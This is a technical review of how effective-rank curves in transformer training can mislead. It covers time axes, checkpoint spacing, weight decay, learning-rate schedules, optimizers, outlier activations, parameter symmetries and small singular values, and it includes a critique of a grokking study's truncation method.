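Whether a change of slope looks abrupt enough to count as a knee depends partly on the time axis. A quantity that grows as the logarithm of the training step is a straight line on a logarithmic axis, but on a linear axis it rises steeply and then seems to level off. One common rule places the knee at the point farthest from a straight line between the two ends of the curve. On a linear axis, that point is step (T − 1)/ln T for a run of T steps, so the knee moves later only because the plot covers more steps.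 It is at step 1,086 if the run stops at step 10,000 and at step 12,046 if the same run continues to step 143,000.

In *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training*, Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues (2025) tracked the ratio of the largest activation to the median in each layer of the Pythia models. In the middle layers, especially of the larger models, this ratio rose smoothly and roughly logarithmically until training ended.

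Checkpoint spacing and smoothing can create corners too. Pythia's public checkpoints were saved at powers of two up to step 512 and then at every thousandth step. If an effective rank dropped within 50 steps around step 1,400, the plot would show a steady slope with corners at steps 1,000 and 2,000, even though the drop occurred between them. A moving average over the last ten checkpoints would also stretch a sudden drop into a gradual one.

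Averaging over random seeds can hide a knee. Suppose every network loses half its rank in a single step, but these drops are spread evenly between steps 6,500 and 21,000, the range over which Mehendale and Chopra's transformers grokked. The average then falls in a straight line for 14,500 steps, although no single network's rank falls gradually. Locating the knee in each run before comparing positions is safer.

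A simple test fits each run with two straight lines that meet at step τ:

y(t) = a + bt + c · max(0, t − τ)

Here y is the effective rank and c is the change in slope at τ. A program tries every possible τ and keeps the one with the smallest squared error. A smooth curve with about as many fitted parameters, such as an S-shaped one, is a fairer comparison than a single straight line, because two lines fit any gradual curve better than one does. The researcher generates artificial runs from the smooth curve plus noise, searches each for its best τ, and records how much the two lines improve on the smooth curve's fit by chance. The noise should keep the correlation between neighbouring checkpoints. A knee is credible if the improvement in the real run exceeds the improvement in nearly all the artificial runs.

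Repeating the run with different seeds then shows what τ depends on. If τ occurs at the same step in every run, the schedule or the checkpoint spacing is the likely cause. If it moves with held-out accuracy from seed to seed, as the steepest drop did in Mehendale and Chopra's transformers, it is more likely related to learning.

*Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) marks stages differently, at points where the curve of the local learning coefficient has zero slope. This coefficient measures how freely the weights can vary without changing the loss much. Most of the resulting stages coincided with a new internal structure or a change in behaviour. For example, a language model first learned which token tends to follow which, and then learned common longer phrases. Turning points in effective-rank curves need the same kind of independent check, however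 a researcher defines them.

### When only the bulk decays

For example, a matrix might start with 128 singular values, all equal to 10. Gradient updates offset weight decay in eight learned directions, so those singular values stay at 10. Nothing offsets it in the other 120, so their singular values are multiplied by 0.999 at every step. Each tenfold drop takes ln 10 / −ln 0.999, or about 2,300 steps.

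| Step | Eight learned values | 120 others | Effective rank | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 128 | 128 |
| 2,300 | 10 | 1 | 80 | 9.2 |
| 4,600 | 10 | 0.1 | 17 | 8.0 |
| 6,900 | 10 | 0.01 | 9 | 8.0 |

The learned part never changes, so the curve can't show when the network learned it. Losing the bulk might still improve the outputs if it had been adding noise to them.

The curve has no abrupt change of slope either. The effective rank is still 122 at step 1,000, falls fastest around step 2,500 and reaches 14 by step 5,000. But on a logarithmic axis from step 1 to step 10,000, the first 1,000 steps take up three quarters of the width, so the curve looks nearly flat for most of the plot and then drops steeply. On a linear axis to step 143,000, the whole fall fits into the first 5% of the width, so the curve looks like an L.

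Xu observed something close to this in a transformer learning to track nested parentheses. The two largest singular values of its query matrix started at 1.39 and 1.36. By step 20,000 in one run with weight decay, the first had fallen only to 1.24, while the second had fallen below 0.001. Without weight decay, the leading values stayed close together. With weight decay, the gap was still small when the network grokked and kept growing long afterwards, so Xu treats it as a consequence of grokking and continued weight decay. In modular arithmetic, the gap is expected to open before grokking.

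A regularizer can also lower the rank while making the model learn less well. *Spectral Weight Decay* (2026) describes a form of weight decay designed to produce low-rank weights. In a 257-million-parameter language model, stronger decay lowered the effective rank but worsened the validation loss.

A researcher can test whether weight decay is shrinking the bulk of the spectrum by plotting the singular values themselves instead of their shares of the total. If it is, the largest values should stay steady while the rest shrink at the decay rate. Resuming training from a checkpoint with weight decay switched off should also stop the fall in effective rank.

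### What makes effective rank rise

If the same example runs in reverse, with noisy updates raising the 120 small singular values from 0.01 to 1, the effective rank rises from 9 to 80 without any learning. Learning new directions can also raise it. If eight more directions grow from zero to the size of the original eight, the effective rank doubles from 8 to 16. It also rises when a dominant direction shrinks. With one singular value of 100 and 127 of 1, the effective rank is 30. If the largest value falls to 10 and the others stay the same, it rises to 116.

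Stronger weight decay can raise the effective rank of the unembedding matrix, even though it lowers the rank of attention matrices. The unembedding matrix turns the last layer's activations into a score for every token. Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues found this effect in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026), where they trained 108 small OLMo-style models with varying weight decay, learning rate, batch size and amount of data. They suggest that decay raises the rank by keeping any one direction from dominating. The nuclear-norm argument concerns two matrices multiplied directly, so it gives no reason to expect decay to lower the rank of the unembedding matrix.

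A matrix's effective rank may fall suddenly when one direction grows to dominate it. The rank of the unembedding matrix in the 14-million-parameter Pythia model dropped abruptly late in training, while the model's loss got worse. Neither happened when Kulkarni and colleagues trained an OLMo model with the same configuration except for how it arranges attention. The top singular value was much larger in the Pythia matrix than in the OLMo one. Kulkarni and colleagues conjecture that the attention design contributed, but they did not establish the cause.

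In the toy model of superposition, a rise does accompany new structure. Superposition means that a network stores more features than it has dimensions, by giving them overlapping directions. The Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of articles on the inner workings of neural networks, writes the model as

x' = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

where x lists the strengths of several features, W squeezes them into fewer dimensions, b is a vector of adjustable offsets, and training tries to make x' equal to x. Each column of W is the direction assigned to one feature. With two hidden dimensions, the effective rank of W can sit near 1.81 and then jump to 2.00, the highest value possible for a matrix with two rows. At 1.81, one singular value is about 2.6 times the other. At 2.00 they are equal.

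Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, explain what the network is moving towards. They found that arrangements in which the feature directions form a regular polygon are critical points of the loss, where the gradient is zero. If k directions of length ℓ are evenly spaced around a circle, with k at least 3, then

WWᵀ = (kℓ²/2) I

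where I is the identity matrix. Both singular values are therefore ℓ√(k/2), and the effective rank is exactly 2. The network becomes more orderly as its spectrum becomes more diffuse, the opposite of the usual reading.

Different arrangements of features can have the same effective rank. A triangle, a pentagon and a hexagon all have a value of 2, and so do two features at right angles with no superposition. The jump is also unreliable. In one set of 20 runs with the same settings, only about a quarter showed a clean plateau followed by a jump, and the individual features had emerged much earlier.

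### Warm-up and learning-rate drops

A change in the learning rate can bend any curve plotted against steps. In *The Stability of Singular Distribution*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how far a weight matrix's singular-value shares, which determine its effective rank, shift between measurements. When they cut the learning rate tenfold at steps 10,200 and 15,300 in a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, the shifts immediately became much smaller both times. When the learning rate declined smoothly, the shifts shrank smoothly too.

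The bound on the movement is proportional to η/‖W‖, the learning rate divided by the size of the weights, because a step of a given size changes a large matrix proportionally less than a small one. The derivation assumes a one-layer transformer whose weights keep growing.

The same tenfold cut in learning rate would produce a real knee in the decaying-bulk example. At step 2,500 the effective rank is 71 and is falling by about 42 per 1,000 steps. If the cut happens then, weight decay removes 0.01% per step instead of 0.1%, and the effective rank falls by only about 4 per 1,000 steps. At step 3,500 it is 67, compared with 35 without the cut. A change-point test would correctly find a knee, but the eight learned values are still at 10.

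This kind of knee disappears if the curve is plotted against the sum of the learning rates so far instead of the step number, because the total shrinkage depends almost entirely on that sum. A knee that still appears needs another explanation. A more direct test is to move the learning-rate drop to a different step and see whether the knee moves with it.

In most training runs, the learning rate changes during at least two periods, warm-up and decay, and either could produce a rise, a fall or a knee. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), warm-up typically lasts for 1 to 5% of pretraining. In one increasingly standard schedule, the learning rate then stays constant until a rapid decay over the last 10 to 20% of steps. In a run of 143,000 steps with this schedule, warm-up would end between steps 1,430 and 7,150, and the decay would start between steps 114,400 and 128,700.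 The first collapse in Li and colleagues' language models coincided with warm-up.

The learning-rate schedule may also affect the final rank. With a weight decay of 0.1, the OLMo-2 models that Han and colleagues trained on 140 tokens per parameter generally had a lower attention rank than both the models trained on 20 and the public model, which had much more training. The length of training can't explain this order. Han and colleagues conjecture that the schedule does, since only the 140-token models had a constant learning rate followed by a final decay. In Kulkarni and colleagues' models, ending the learning-rate decay at 10% of the peak, instead of 1% or zero, left the unembedding matrix with a slightly higher rank and the model with a worse loss.

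Slower change in the spectrum also doesn't reliably indicate progress. Zhang and colleagues found that weight decay kept the spectrum changing more and gave a lower final loss, while cutting the learning rate made it change less and also lowered the loss.

### The optimizer

Muon nearly equalizes the singular values of each update, so directions with large singular values can't outgrow the others as easily. In *Muon^p*, Dong and Sawin (2026) built a family of optimizers between Muon and ordinary gradient descent by raising each singular value of the gradient to a power p. If a gradient has singular values of 1 and 0.001, the update's singular values are 1 and 1 with Muon (p = 0), 1 and 0.1 with p = 1/3, and 1 and 0.001 with ordinary gradient descent (p = 1).

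In networks trained from random weights, the average effective rank declined slowly with Muon. With p between 0 and 1, it dropped sharply early on and continued to fall. Muon reached the lower loss, so the curve that looked more like compression came from the method that performed worse. When fine-tuning an already trained model, p between 0 and 1 performed better than Muon.

*Spectrally Targeted Muon* (2026) reports that equalizing only the large singular values of each update was enough to keep the weight spectrum stable. This suggests that Muon works mainly by stopping the top directions from dominating.

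Differences in loss don't fully explain the optimizer's effect on effective rank. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) proves for a simple model that Muon's solution has a higher effective rank than Adam's at the same loss. *How the Optimizer Shapes Learned Solutions in Equivariant Neural Networks* (2026) reports higher effective and stable ranks with Muon in most layers of three networks that classify 3D shapes. In one network, the effective rank of the final layer's activations was about twice as high with Muon. In *Muown* (2026), a variant of Muon also kept the effective rank of batch gradients higher throughout training than Muon itself did.

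The size of the effect depends on the task. *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (Beneventano, Abdelmoneum and Poggio, 2026), a paper written almost entirely by an AI system, compared AdamW and Muon in two small transformers. AdamW's stable rank collapsed on Shakespeare's text but not on CIFAR-10 images, while Muon's did not collapse on either. Muon had the lower validation loss on text, but AdamW did better on images.

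Sharpness-aware training can lower the weight, gradient and representation ranks together. To find solutions that tolerate small changes in the weights, each step moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. Zhong, Milsom and Murray (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Muon*, varied ρ in a small vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100. Muon generally kept all three ranks higher than AdamW did. When ρ became too large, all three fell, and so did validation accuracy.

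The three ranks agreed here in a case that Zhong and colleagues interpret as a loss of capacity, so agreement among them does not by itself show useful compression. Zhong and colleagues compared the best checkpoints of separate runs, so their curves show the effect of ρ and not the course of training. The late fall in Mehendale and Chopra's MLP shows that an optimizer can also change the shape of the curve within a single run.

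### A single very large activation

Some activations in language models are thousands of times larger than the median, typically at the start-of-text token. One token with such an activation can make a whole layer look compressed. If 512 tokens have perpendicular activation vectors of length 1, the effective rank of the activation matrix is 512. If the first token's vector then grows to length 1,000 while the other 511 stay the same, the effective rank falls to 15.6 and the entropy rank on squared values falls to 1.01.

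*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version. The top direction holds at least M/(M + R) of the total squared length, where M is the squared length of the large vector and R is the sum of the squared lengths of all the others.

They also tested the cause directly by removing the first MLP block's contribution to the opening marker in the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA 3 model. This kept the marker's activations close in size to those of the other tokens, and the entropy of the squared singular values stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 in the middle layers instead of falling to 0.02. In some other models, the large activations build up in several stages, and they had to remove every stage to eliminate the compression.

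In two Pythia models, the large activations and the fall in entropy appeared together around step 1,000. However, Pythia has no public checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000, a warm-up lasting 1% of training would end soon after step 1,000, and Zhang and colleagues found that the weight spectra of their GPT-2 model changed most during the first 1,000 steps. A knee near step 1,000 in a Pythia curve therefore has several possible explanations that don't require a change in what the model has learned.

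Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues found that in the first and last few layers, the large activations peaked during the first 60,000 steps and then shrank, while in the middle layers they kept growing. These changes alone could make the representation rank fall and then recover in the outer layers but keep falling in the middle ones.

Whether this explanation applies depends on which tokens the researcher includes. Li and colleagues kept only the last token of each long sequence, so an outlier at the opening marker could not directly produce their three phases. Such an outlier is more likely to affect measurements that stack all the tokens of a document, which researchers can easily check by leaving out the first token and measuring again. The large activations barely depend on the text, so a fall that they cause is weak evidence about how the model represents the text. The model may still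 rely on these activations. Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues cite earlier work in which removing them could make a model fail, while replacing them with their average could preserve its function.

### Matching shapes to causes

Several causes can act in the same run, so confirming one of those in the table does not rule out the rest.

| Shape of the curve | Possible cause | Measurement that would separate it |
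|---|---|---|
| Gradual fall | Weight decay removes unused directions | Plot the singular values themselves; resume from a checkpoint without decay |
| Gradual fall | The optimizer favours large directions | Train to the same loss with Muon |
| Gradual fall | The network replaces memorized answers with a rule | Compare with networks that have only memorized, at the same step and with the same decay |
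| Sudden fall or knee | Learning-rate change | Plot against summed learning rate; move the change to another step |
| Sudden fall or knee | Checkpoint spacing, smoothing or the time axis | Save closer checkpoints; fit unsmoothed runs on both axes |
| Sudden fall or knee | One very large activation or weight direction | Measure again without that token or direction |
| Sudden fall or knee | The network learns a rule | Check whether the knee moves with held-out accuracy across seeds |
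| Rise | New learned directions | Remove the new directions and measure held-out loss |
| Rise | Noise enters the weights | Train two copies of a checkpoint on different batches and see whether the new directions agree |
| Rise | A dominant direction shrinks | Plot the largest singular value separately |
| Fall, then rise | A large activation grows and then shrinks | Measure again without the first token |
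| Fall, then rise | Warm-up, followed by learning of new directions | Change the length of warm-up |
| Rise, then fall | Learning adds directions, then decay removes redundant ones | Switch off decay at the peak |
| Flat | The random bulk hides a few learned directions | Look for singular values above the range of a random matrix |

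## When a matrix's rank and its function come apart

A fall in effective rank describes only the matrix, even when it wasn't caused by the schedule, the optimizer or an outlier. Many different matrices can implement the same function, so two networks can give identical outputs on every input even if the first layer has a high effective rank in one and a low effective rank in the other.

### Identical outputs, different spectra

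Multiplying the input of a ReLU by a positive factor multiplies its output by the same factor. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) uses this property to change a network's weights without changing its function. For any hidden neuron and any α > 0, it multiplies the neuron's incoming weights and bias by α and divides its outgoing weights by α.

If two consecutive weight matrices are both the 2 by 2 identity, each has an effective rank of 2. Rescaling the first neuron between them by α = 100 gives the first matrix singular values of 100 and 1 and the second 1 and 0.01, so the effective rank of both drops to 1.06. The input (3, 5) then produces hidden values of (300, 5) instead of (3, 5), but the output is still (3, 5). The first neuron's variance grows 10,000-fold, which usually changes the representation rank too. The gradient of its incoming weights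 becomes 100 times smaller.

Rescaling can't change the exact rank, but a large enough α on one active neuron brings the effective rank of its layer as close to 1 as desired. Some other measures of complexity don't change under rescaling, as *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) shows for its own measure.

Normalization creates a similar ambiguity. Many transformer layers normalize their input and then multiply each coordinate by a learned gain before applying the weight matrix. Software can store the gains separately or fold them into the matrix. If the matrix is the 2 by 2 identity and the gains are 9 and 1, the matrix's effective rank is 2.00 with the gains stored separately and 1.38 with them folded in.

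The unembedding matrix can also change without affecting the model's predictions. Adding the same vector to every token's row shifts all the scores equally, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. With 50,000 tokens and a vector of length 1, this adds a rank-one matrix whose singular value is √50,000, or about 224, which could easily dominate the spectrum. Weilun Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, therefore folded in the gains and subtracted the average row before computing singular values. If the average row isn't subtracted, a sudden fall in the matrix's effective rank may come from a direction that has no effect on predictions.

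In attention, the freedom is larger still. If X holds the token vectors, the attention scores are proportional to

XW_Q (XW_K)ᵀ = X W_Q W_Kᵀ Xᵀ

where W_Q and W_K are the query and key matrices. *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) proves that replacing W_Q by W_Q P and W_K by W_K P⁻ᵀ leaves every score unchanged for any invertible P, because P and its inverse cancel in the middle. Suppose W_Q stretches two directions by 4 and 1, and W_K stretches the same two by 1 and 4. Each has an effective rank of 1.65. If P halves the first direction and doubles the second, both matrices stretch both directions by 2, and their effective ranks rise to 2.00. A researcher who plotted either matrix would see it become more diffuse, although the attention pattern had not changed at all.

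Weight decay reduces this freedom in practice. Among equivalent versions of a network, it favors the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. In that version, each ReLU neuron's incoming weights, including any bias that also decays, have the same sum of squares as its outgoing weights. Similarly, the query and key matrices have the same singular values, which are the square roots of the singular values of their product. So an arbitrary rescaling is unlikely to explain a curve from a long run with weight decay. Rescaling is a greater risk when comparing networks trained with different optimizers or decay strengths, or models stored in different formats.

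### When to measure the product

For attention, the simplest solution is to measure W_Q W_Kᵀ and the product of the value and output matrices, neither of which depends on P. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) treats these two products as the standard description of a head, because together they determine what it does. The objection affects Yunis and colleagues' curves for separate query and key matrices, but not the attention results of Kobayashi and colleagues or of Boix-Adserà and colleagues, which concern such products.

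The product has to be computed separately for each head, because multiplying the stacked query matrix by the stacked key matrix would add up the heads' score matrices, which the network never does. In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one key head. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) shows that P must then be the same throughout the group, but each query head's product with the shared key matrix still does not depend on P.

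Many recent models use rotary position embeddings, which encode a token's position by rotating pairs of coordinates in its query and key. P must then commute with these rotations. *GaugeQuant* (2026) shows that the only rotations P can still apply are those within each pair, which don't change the singular values. The singular values can still change, however, because each pair can be stretched by its own factor in the queries and shrunk by the same factor in the keys. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) describes the simplest case, in which every pair in a head has the same factor. This leaves the head's own effective rank unchanged but changes the effective rank of a matrix that stacks several heads. With rotary embeddings, W_Q W_Kᵀ also describes only how a token attends to its own position. At other distances, a rotation comes between the two matrices, so a full description needs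 one product for each distance.

Multiplying the matrices doesn't help with an MLP block, because there is a nonlinearity between them. A researcher can instead rescale every ReLU neuron so that its incoming and outgoing weights have equal length before measuring the spectrum. This removes the arbitrary scales, but the spectrum still describes a matrix rather than the function.

### Inputs that never occur

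*Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) points out that weights acting only on input directions absent from the data can take any value without changing the network's outputs on that data. In pictures of handwritten digits, for instance, some corner pixels are always black, so the weights on those pixels have no effect. Suppose a first layer has ten nonzero singular values, all equal to 1, with two for input directions that occur in the data and eight for directions that don't. Setting those eight to zero lowers the layer's effective rank from 10 to 2 without changing any output on the data.

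Weight decay makes this change during training, because the data produce no gradient in those eight directions to offset it. The resulting fall in effective rank would look like compression, but the network would only be losing weights it had never used.

The opposite error is also possible, because a direction with a small singular value may carry a large signal. If inputs have a standard deviation of 20 along a direction with a singular value of 0.5, the output has a standard deviation of 10, compared with only 2 for a direction with a singular value of 2 and an input standard deviation of 1. Multiplying W by the square root of the input covariance before computing the spectrum corrects for this. The resulting spectrum depends on the dataset as well as the weights.

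### The same spectrum in a different basis

Layers whose weight matrices have the same spectrum can also compute different functions. Rotating a weight matrix's outputs leaves its singular values unchanged, but if a ReLU follows, the rotation changes what the layer computes. For example, the 2×2 identity matrix and a 45-degree rotation both have an effective rank of 2. Followed by ReLU, the identity sends (0, 1) to itself, while the rotation sends it to (0, 0.71), because the rotated first coordinate is negative and ReLU sets it to zero.

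A rotation would mix neurons together, which matters if individual neurons have meanings. Researchers long doubted that they do, since many neurons respond to seemingly unrelated inputs. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that this evidence was misread. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata treated each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Roughly 90% of these halves had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% were not yet understood. Cammarata notes that the figures depend on what counts as one job.

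Other recent results support the same conclusion. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellows program, examined what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. One neuron, for example, promotes the word "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to break activations into simpler parts.

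Effective rank can't detect sparsity in the neuron basis, which is another kind of simplicity. If every token activates exactly one of 1,000 neurons, and each neuron is used equally often, the activation matrix has an effective rank of 1,000, even though each token's representation is as simple as possible. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, found activations closer to this sparse case than to a low-rank one. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each pass in the expert layers of a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, the loss rose by only 2.9%.

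Counting active neurons is also ambiguous, because a larger model can be sparser by the share of neurons it needs but more complex by the number. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) compared 23 models, allowing the same rise in loss in each. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000.

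### More features than dimensions

Superposition is another reason a representation with low effective rank may not be simple. Effective rank can't exceed the number of dimensions, but a network may store many more features than dimensions if only a few features are active at a time. In 2023, Anthropic researchers writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into as many as 131,072 features.

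Suppose a 100-dimensional layer stores 100 features along perpendicular directions, and the features vary independently with equal variance. Its representation rank is 100. If the layer instead stores 1,000 such features along random directions, its representation rank is about 95, even though it distinguishes ten times as many features. A fall in representation rank could therefore mean either that the network has dropped features or that it has packed more of them into the same space.

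Cammarata disputes that superposition explains the classic examples of neurons with unrelated functions. If Cammarata is right, the second possibility may be less common in real networks. We still can't use effective rank to distinguish the two possibilities, because it counts dimensions, not features.

### Full-rank matrices and a few training directions

The strongest experimental claim that rank and function diverge comes from a study of grokking, *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank*, by Yongzhong Xu, who also wrote the paper on early warning signals of grokking. Xu trained transformers on three tasks at once: addition, multiplication and x² + y², all modulo 97. The tasks shared the transformer layers but had separate output heads. Xu tested three model sizes, from 315,000 to 2.2 million parameters, each with five weight decays from 0.1 to 1.0, and all 15 networks grokked.

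Yongzhong Xu then tried to rebuild each network from a simplified version of its change during training, ΔW = W_final − W_init. One method truncated the change in every transformer matrix to rank k, added it to the initial weights, and kept the trained heads and embeddings. At rank 50, the truncated changes held about 88% of the total squared size, but accuracy was still at chance, about 1%. Accuracy began to recover only at ranks of 80 to 100.

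The other main method treated all of a network's parameters as one long vector. Yongzhong Xu stacked the changes in this vector at successive checkpoints, found their leading directions, and projected the final change onto a few of them. Two to six directions were enough to recover 95% of each network's normal accuracy on all three tasks.

| Network | Decay | Each matrix cut to rank 64 | Five trajectory directions |
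|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, width 128 | 0.1 | 67.3% | 96.8% |
| 2 layers, width 128 | 1.0 | 3.5% | 96.9% |
| 4 layers, width 128 | 0.1 | 86.9% | 95.2% |
| 4 layers, width 128 | 1.0 | 3.3% | 98.5% |
| 4 layers, width 256 | 0.1 | 74.2% | 97.3% |
| 4 layers, width 256 | 1.0 | 8.2% | 99.4% |

The introduction gives the accuracy at rank 64 as about 1%, but the paper's results range from 3% to 87%. A third method was to flatten the change in each matrix and look for directions that the 12 or 24 matrices shared. With half the possible directions, accuracy was between 1% and 11%.

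The tasks were easier to separate. Removing ten gradient directions associated with addition lowered accuracy on addition by 10 to 35 percentage points and changed accuracy on the other two tasks by less than 1 point. But removing any of the first three trajectory directions damaged performance on all three tasks. Yongzhong Xu concludes that the solution is "holographic", meaning that it depends on coordinated changes across all the matrices and that each matrix is effectively full rank. On this account, stronger weight decay moves essential information into the smaller singular values.

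### What truncating the change puts back

Another explanation, which the paper does not consider, is that truncation restored random weights that training had removed. If decay leaves a fraction c = (1 − ηλ)^T of the initial matrix W₀ after T steps, and L contains everything the updates added, after decay, the final matrix is W_T = cW₀ + L and the change is

ΔW = L − (1 − c)W₀

The learning rate η was 0.001. With a weight decay of 0.1, the smallest network grokked around step 157,000, when c was about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. With a weight decay of 1.0, the largest had grokked by step 6,400, when c was about 0.002. In both cases the initial matrix had almost vanished from the final weights, so ΔW was close to L − W₀.

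Rebuilding the network means adding the truncated ΔW to all of W₀. The truncated ΔW then has to cancel W₀, which would take all of W₀'s directions because W₀ is random. If R is the part of ΔW that truncation discards, the rebuilt matrix is W_T − R. When L has low rank, R is mostly −W₀ along the discarded directions, so subtracting R puts that part of W₀ back.

The error can be large even when truncation keeps 88% of the squared size of ΔW. If the final and initial weights are nearly uncorrelated, then

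‖R‖² = 0.12 ‖ΔW‖² ≈ 0.12 (‖W_T‖² + ‖W₀‖²)

| Size of the final matrix relative to the initial one | Squared error relative to the final matrix |
|---|---|
| Twice as large | 0.15 |
| Equal | 0.24 |
| Half | 0.60 |
| One third | 1.20 |

In the last row, the error is larger than the matrix the method was meant to recover. This could also explain why the results worsened with weight decay. The change contains about the same amount of W₀ at every decay strength, but stronger decay usually leaves smaller final weights, so the same random remainder causes a larger relative error. The paper does not report the sizes of the weights, which would test this explanation directly.

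The spectra of the changes fit this explanation fairly well. Capturing 90% of the squared size took 44 to 52% of the directions, and capturing 99% took 77 to 80%. For a random square matrix, the shares are 51% and 77%. For a random matrix twice as long as it is wide, like the MLP matrices here, they are 66% and 93%. With four square matrices and two MLP matrices per layer, the average would be 56% and 82%, so the changes were only slightly more concentrated than random matrices. In the largest network, the share needed for 90% rose from 44% to 50% as decay increased, as expected if the random part became more dominant. In the other two networks it hardly changed, which fits the explanation less well.

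The same algebra helps explain why the trajectory method worked. When the network is flattened into a vector, its entire random initialization is a single direction, so one trajectory direction can cancel all of it. The final change is also a single vector, and keeping only that vector would rebuild the network perfectly. Recovery from five directions therefore describes the path of training. It does not mean the network is five-dimensional, because each direction contains as many numbers as the weights. The third method probably failed for a related reason, since the changes in different matrices contain independent random vectors that no small set of directions can represent.

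None of this shows that the learned matrices have low rank. When Yongzhong Xu truncated the changes to the output heads to rank 64, the heads kept more than 99% accuracy, so restoring some random weights is not always harmful. Three tasks may also need more directions than one task does. Truncating W_T itself, or W_T − cW₀, in the same 15 networks would be the decisive test. When Mehendale and Chopra truncated the MLP input matrix itself in a transformer trained only on addition, keeping 13 directions preserved almost all of its accuracy.

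### Small singular values in language models

Yunis and colleagues' removal of half the spectrum suggested that the larger singular values matter most, but some small ones matter too. In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) divided each matrix's singular values into ten equal groups and removed one group at a time from all the matrices of one type in a 410-million-parameter Pythia model. Removing the largest tenth always did serious damage. In the MLP matrices, however, removing the smallest tenth did more damage than removing a group from the middle of the spectrum.

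Staats and colleagues also compared the matrices' input directions with the main directions in which the inputs varied. In the MLP matrices, the overlap was high for the largest and smallest singular values and low for those in between. The overlap for the smallest values emerged late in pretraining. This is consistent with a small singular value being able to carry a strong signal, although the study did not compare removals that changed the layer's output by the same amount.

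Removing the smallest tenth of the singular values from the language model BERT before fine-tuning it on yes-or-no questions hardly affected its accuracy, but removing them after fine-tuning reduced it sharply. Staats and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning makes small singular values important. However, fine-tuning after the removal also gave the network a chance to adapt to it, so the comparison does not prove that fine-tuning stored new information in those values.

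A further experiment shows that small singular values can matter even when they contain nothing learned. Staats and colleagues froze the first two layers of an image classifier at their random initial values and trained the rest. They then removed small singular values from those two layers until 80% of the sum of the singular values was gone. Accuracy fell to chance, while the same procedure lowered a fully trained network's accuracy only from 53.5% to about 50%. The later layers had apparently learned to rely on details of the random matrices. A drop in accuracy after truncation is therefore evidence that the network uses the removed directions, but not that training put information there.

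Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, used random-matrix theory to separate the large outliers in a matrix's spectrum from the bulk. Removing all the outliers from the attention matrices of Mistral-7B lowered its scores on all three benchmarks to near chance. In the original 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, removing a large random subset of the bulk lowered the score by only 0.7 points on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, but by 6 points on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. Removing 7,013 bulk values from the value matrices of LLaMA 3 lowered its MMLU score to chance.

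However, the boundary between outliers and bulk looks too low. Dewage and colleagues estimate the noise level from the median squared singular value. Combined with the standard formula for the edge of the bulk, this estimate would class about 31% of a purely random square matrix's singular values as outliers, or about 1,290 of 4,096. That is only slightly fewer than the 1,390 to 1,520 they count per matrix in LLaMA 2. Removing Mistral's outliers therefore meant removing most of the squared Frobenius norm of its query and output matrices, which would probably break the model regardless of where the learned structure lay.

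In contrast, *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) reports that disturbing the components with the smallest singular values, which together make up the last 30% of a matrix's squared size, had minor or negligible effects on general ability, while equally strong disturbances to the leading components damaged it sharply. The effect of small singular values seems to depend on the matrix, the test and whether the model has been fine-tuned.

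Weilun Xu explains why small singular values can matter in the unembedding matrix. After "She poured the milk into the", a model might give "cup" and "glass" a probability of 50% each. Raising the score of "cup" by 0.5 and lowering that of "glass" by 0.5 changes the probabilities to 73% and 27%. The same changes to the scores of two very unlikely words have almost no effect. Singular values don't reflect this difference, because they measure how much a direction changes the scores of all tokens, regardless of how probable each token is.

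Weilun Xu changed the final activations of ten Pythia, Llama and Qwen models along the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values. These changes moved the scores less than random changes of the same length, but on average they altered the predictions and the loss several times as much. The average depended on a minority of texts, since these changes altered the predictions more than random ones did in only 47 to 68% of texts. The affected texts were mostly those where the two most likely tokens differed strongly along these directions.

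Truncation had the same problem. Removing the 5, 10 or 20% of directions with the smallest singular values always increased the loss more than removing the same number of random directions. Removing the directions with the smallest expected effect on predictions avoided this at 10 and 20% in all ten models. As with Mehendale and Chopra's output-based count in grokking, measuring what the network produces is more informative.

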